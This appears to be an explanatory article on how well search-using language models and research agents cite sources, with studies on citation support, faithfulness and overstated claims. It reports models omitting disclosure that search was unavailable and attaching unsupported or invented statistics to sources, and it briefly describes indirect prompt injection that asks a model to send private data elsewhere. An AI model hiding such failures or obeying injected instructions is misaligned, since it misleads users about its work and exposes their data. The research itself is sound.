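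Searching can be cheap. HalluHard's judge used about $0.11 of search queries to check roughly 120 claims in ten answers, and most of its cost came from the model that read the results. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check a similar set of claims because they first had to understand the papers.

Reading from the web also exposes a model to text written to manipulate it. In an indirect prompt injection, a page or document contains instructions to the model, such as a request to send private data elsewhere. OpenAI reports that, on a set of 1,810 such attacks, attackers given 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

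Language models make few errors on well-documented subjects even without search, so search can remove only a few. OpenAI's charts for the GPT-5 models cover two tests that check the individual claims in long answers. On questions about general concepts, GPT-5-thinking's error rate was 1.1% without browsing and 0.7% with it. On FActScore, which uses biographies, browsing lowered the rate from 3.7% to 1.0%.

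Retrieval helps least when no document contains the answer. In the First Proof tests, for example, a search could find related theorems but not the missing step of an unpublished proof. Similarly, retrieved pages can supply evidence for a historian's judgement about causes, but they can't settle it.

The search tool can also fail. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a task that normally requires search while the tool is unavailable, then checking whether the final answer discloses that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this disclosure ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Without it, a user may assume that the model looked something up when the whole answer came from memory.

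## Can a retrieval system imitate a sourced answer?

Even with search, many of the claims about research papers in HalluHard cited a real source that did not support them. Footnotes are part of the form of an expert answer. They tend to follow statistics, dates and surprising claims, and a language model can learn that pattern. Search also gives the model working links to cite. Whether a page supports the sentence it is cited for is a matter of content, and a model can get that wrong even if every link works. Quotation marks are also part of the form, but a quotation is right only if the source contains those words.

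### Measuring whether citations support an answer

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

They treat almost every statement about the outside world as needing a source, however obvious it is.

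Suppose a user asks whether naps are good for you, and a system with search writes four sentences, each with a link. Every link works, but the third page supports only half of the sentence that cites it.

| Sentence | Link | What the page contains | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In a trial of 412 adults, a twenty-minute nap improved recall of word lists. | A | A report of the trial, which also found that the effect faded within a week | Yes |
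| 2. One health service advises keeping naps under half an hour. | B | That health service's advice | Yes |
| 3. Nurses who nap on night shifts feel more alert and make fewer errors. | C | A survey in which nurses who napped felt more alert, with nothing about errors | No |
| 4. The benefit to memory fades within a week. | None | | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 67%. If the system deleted link C, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 50%. If it attached all three links to every sentence, recall would rise to 75%, because the trial report supports sentence 4. But only three of the 12 citations would then support their sentence, so precision would fall to 25%.

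Liu and colleagues give credit for partial support only when a sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone, so Link C gets no credit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a looser test and passes a citation if the cited text supports some key points of the statement. Link C would probably pass, giving the same answer a precision of 100%. Neither measure checks whether the cited page is correct.

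### Four ways a sourced answer can fail

The little-known historian from the earlier examples was born in Grenoble. A system with search could answer a question about her birthplace badly in four ways.

| Failure | Example | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right passage | The results are all about other historians. | Check whether the fetched passages contain an answer. |
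| The passage is insufficient | An obituary mentions only that she grew up in the Alps, and the model names a city anyway. | Sort questions by whether the passages are sufficient, then count wrong answers and refusals. |
| The passage conflicts with memory | The page gives Grenoble, but the model's weights favour Lyon. | Put a wrong name in a passage and see which answer the model gives. |
| The citation comes afterwards | The model recalls Grenoble from its weights, then links to a page about the city. | Plant the answer's wording in another passage and see whether the model cites it. |

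In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A system can apply this test before it answers, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer.

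Searches often don't return enough information to answer a question. For one set of questions, the top five passages from a Wikipedia search were sufficient for only about 44%. For another set, where people had picked the web pages by hand, the figure was 77%. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different questions.

Joren and colleagues also labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, 63 with sufficient passages and 52 without. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, refusals and wrong answers.

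| Model | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 54 / 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 2 / 14 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 5 / 13 | 23 / 62 / 15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71 / 3 / 25 | 10 / 56 / 35 |

When the passages were insufficient, the models usually declined to answer. But when Claude or Gemini 1.5 Pro did answer, about four in five answers were wrong. Having any passages also seems to make models more willing to answer. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 19% with them, while Claude's refusals fell from 84% to 52%. Some of that drop is intended, since the passages often contained the answer. All these models are from 2024, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

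To study conflicts between a model's memory and a passage, researchers replace a name in the passage with a wrong one, or have a model write a passage that supports a wrong answer. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites one such test, ClashEval, in which models dropped a correct answer from memory in favour of a wrong one from a passage more than 60% of the time. It's hard to say how often a model should follow a passage over its memory, because a model that always trusted its memory would get no benefit from a page that corrected it. A model that repeats an error from a page can also have perfect citation precision, because the page does support the sentence.

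Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied citations that a model adds to an answer it already had. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the statement. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

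Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. They reasoned that a stray phrase is not evidence, so a model that relied on the original passage should not cite the altered one.

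When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. With the phrase added, it cited 57% of relevant passages it had not cited before and 55% of passages it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of altered passages the model cited. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were added after it had settled on an answer. A relevant passage with the answer added may also look like real support. The experiment does show that matching words can attract a citation, at least in this one model.

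### Legal, news and medical tools

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and another, Thomson Reuters, said that retrieval avoided hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, report the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, in which the researchers fixed their plan before collecting results. Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but far more than the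 advertising implied.

The largest study of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

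Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. The EBU and BBC report that 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. In some answers, the assistant attributed a false claim to a news organisation that had not made it, which misled the reader and damaged the organisation's reputation. The assessors may have been stricter because their employers have a stake in how AI companies use their reporting, but the gap between Gemini and the others is too large for that to explain.

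SourceCheckup, a method described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), tests medical citations one fact at a time. A model writes questions from medical texts, and the models under test answer in two or three sentences with links for every medical fact. Another model splits each answer into separate facts, and a judge marks whether the cited source contains each one. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not ensure fully supported answers, even for models with retrieval. A tool's score also depends heavily on whether researchers count facts or whole answers, since one unsupported fact fails a whole answer.

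### Research agents in 2026

Deep research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models in this role. For each citation, a program checked whether the link worked, and a judge model checked whether the page was on the right topic and supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
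|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Readers who click on a few links to see whether they look right will find little wrong with any of these reports. To notice the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, they would have to compare the linked pages with the sentences that cite them. The figures in the last column may be somewhat too low, because the program applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without one, and the link may belong only to the last sentence.

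More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls (such as searches) rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models confused their sources or attempted more difficult claims.

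Another possible cause is that agents cite pages they have barely read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. An excerpt that short may include a study's main result but probably leaves out its limitations.

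The paper measures "smoothing", in which a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources justify. For example, one report stated that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data while strictly preserving privacy. The cited evidence showed that the method reduces the data problem and the privacy problem but eliminates neither. A judge model scored each main claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. For one set of questions, the table gives the share of claims that scored at least 3, the level the researchers consider materially misleading.

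| System | Claims that scored at least 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

These rates may be too high. When a person scored a sample of the claims, they gave 3 or above to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since Gemini was worst and the two GPT models were best on all four sets of questions.

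Errors can also enter when one agent passes notes to another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences through three open-source systems in which some agents search and take notes and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model than the other two systems' orchestrators.

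MS-Agent scored low partly because of a formatting fault: its reports sometimes cited internal notes instead of the original documents. TrajectoryKit's failure is closer to pure imitation, because its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit was still competitive with MS-Agent on a common measure of report quality, so a reader who judged the reports by how thorough they seemed would have had little warning of the invented statistics.

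In ordinary use, too, chatbots mostly cite real pages, but those pages often don't support the claims they follow. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including about 48,700 replies that used search, and ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through recent models. They found that 1% to 2% of the links were invented. The citation directly after a claim supported only 30% to 46% of claims. Many of the rest had support in other pages the search had returned, some of which did not appear in the answer. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the system had retrieved, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

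Citation links have become very reliable since 2023, but there is no clear sign that the cited sources support the claims more often. Citation precision was 74.5% in 2023. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% in 2025, and the leading models in Onweller's test scored 39% to 77% in 2026. The later systems wrote long reports on harder questions, so they could have improved even though the scores are similar.

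Citation scores also depend heavily on the definitions and judges used. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% to 94% from DeepResearch Bench, a test that supplied some of Onweller's questions. On another test, DRACO, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Comparisons that use one method are more informative, but their results conflict. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the rate of significant issues in answers to BBC questions fell from 51% in February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study. In Onweller's results, however, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

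### Do checking, quoting and declining help?

The best argument for a sourced answer is that a reader can check it even when it is wrong. Anyone who opens link C in the nap example will find that the survey doesn't mention errors, whereas an answer from memory gives the reader no source to check. This advantage doesn't require the citation to be faithful. A page that confirms Berlin as the capital is useful whether or not the model needed it. Faithfulness matters more when the page changes, since a model that answers from memory may not use the correction.

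But checking takes time, as the students who checked claims for HalluHard found, and readers may not know which answers to check. Liu and colleagues found that the search engines whose answers people rated as most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. The correlation was −0.96, but across only four systems. One likely reason is that copying closely from a page makes citations more accurate but answers less relevant. Readers also can't use links to check claims that have none, such as the unsupported premises in AI-written proofs.

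A program could check each sentence against its source before the user sees the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking medical answers claim by claim, because answers with retrieval can still contain false statements. Checkers also make mistakes. In a sample of 50 sentences, the checker that Hirsch and colleagues built gave the same label as people 76% of the time, so deleting every flagged sentence would probably remove some good ones.

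Checking sentences separately can also miss smoothing, because a cited page may support a claim that other cited pages qualify. Singha Roy and colleagues tried to prevent smoothing by giving models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or both. The table gives the share of claims that scored at least 3.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
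|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the problem for both models without shortening the reports. This result also lends some support to the idea that reading only excerpts causes part of the smoothing.

Good evidence supports quoting sources. In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 3.8% of the excerpts that an agent copied word for word from one document, but in 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents. The mistakes in excerpts came from missing context. When the researchers gave the orchestrator excerpts instead of notes, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, with almost no change in report quality. An instruction not to use uncited information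 raised recall by about as much. The gains in recall are less certain than the difference in error rates between excerpts and notes, because they come from 50 questions and have standard errors of about four points. A program can also check a quotation without a judge by searching the page for the exact words.

It is hard to make a system decline only the questions it would get wrong. A system that refused whenever its retrieved passages were insufficient would lose some correct answers. On three standard sets of questions, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages, sometimes from memory and sometimes by luck. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer when the passages were insufficient. On one test, its refusals fell from 12% to 2% and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.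 A separate program worked better. It combined a test of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's stated confidence, and it raised the share of correct answers among attempted questions by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.
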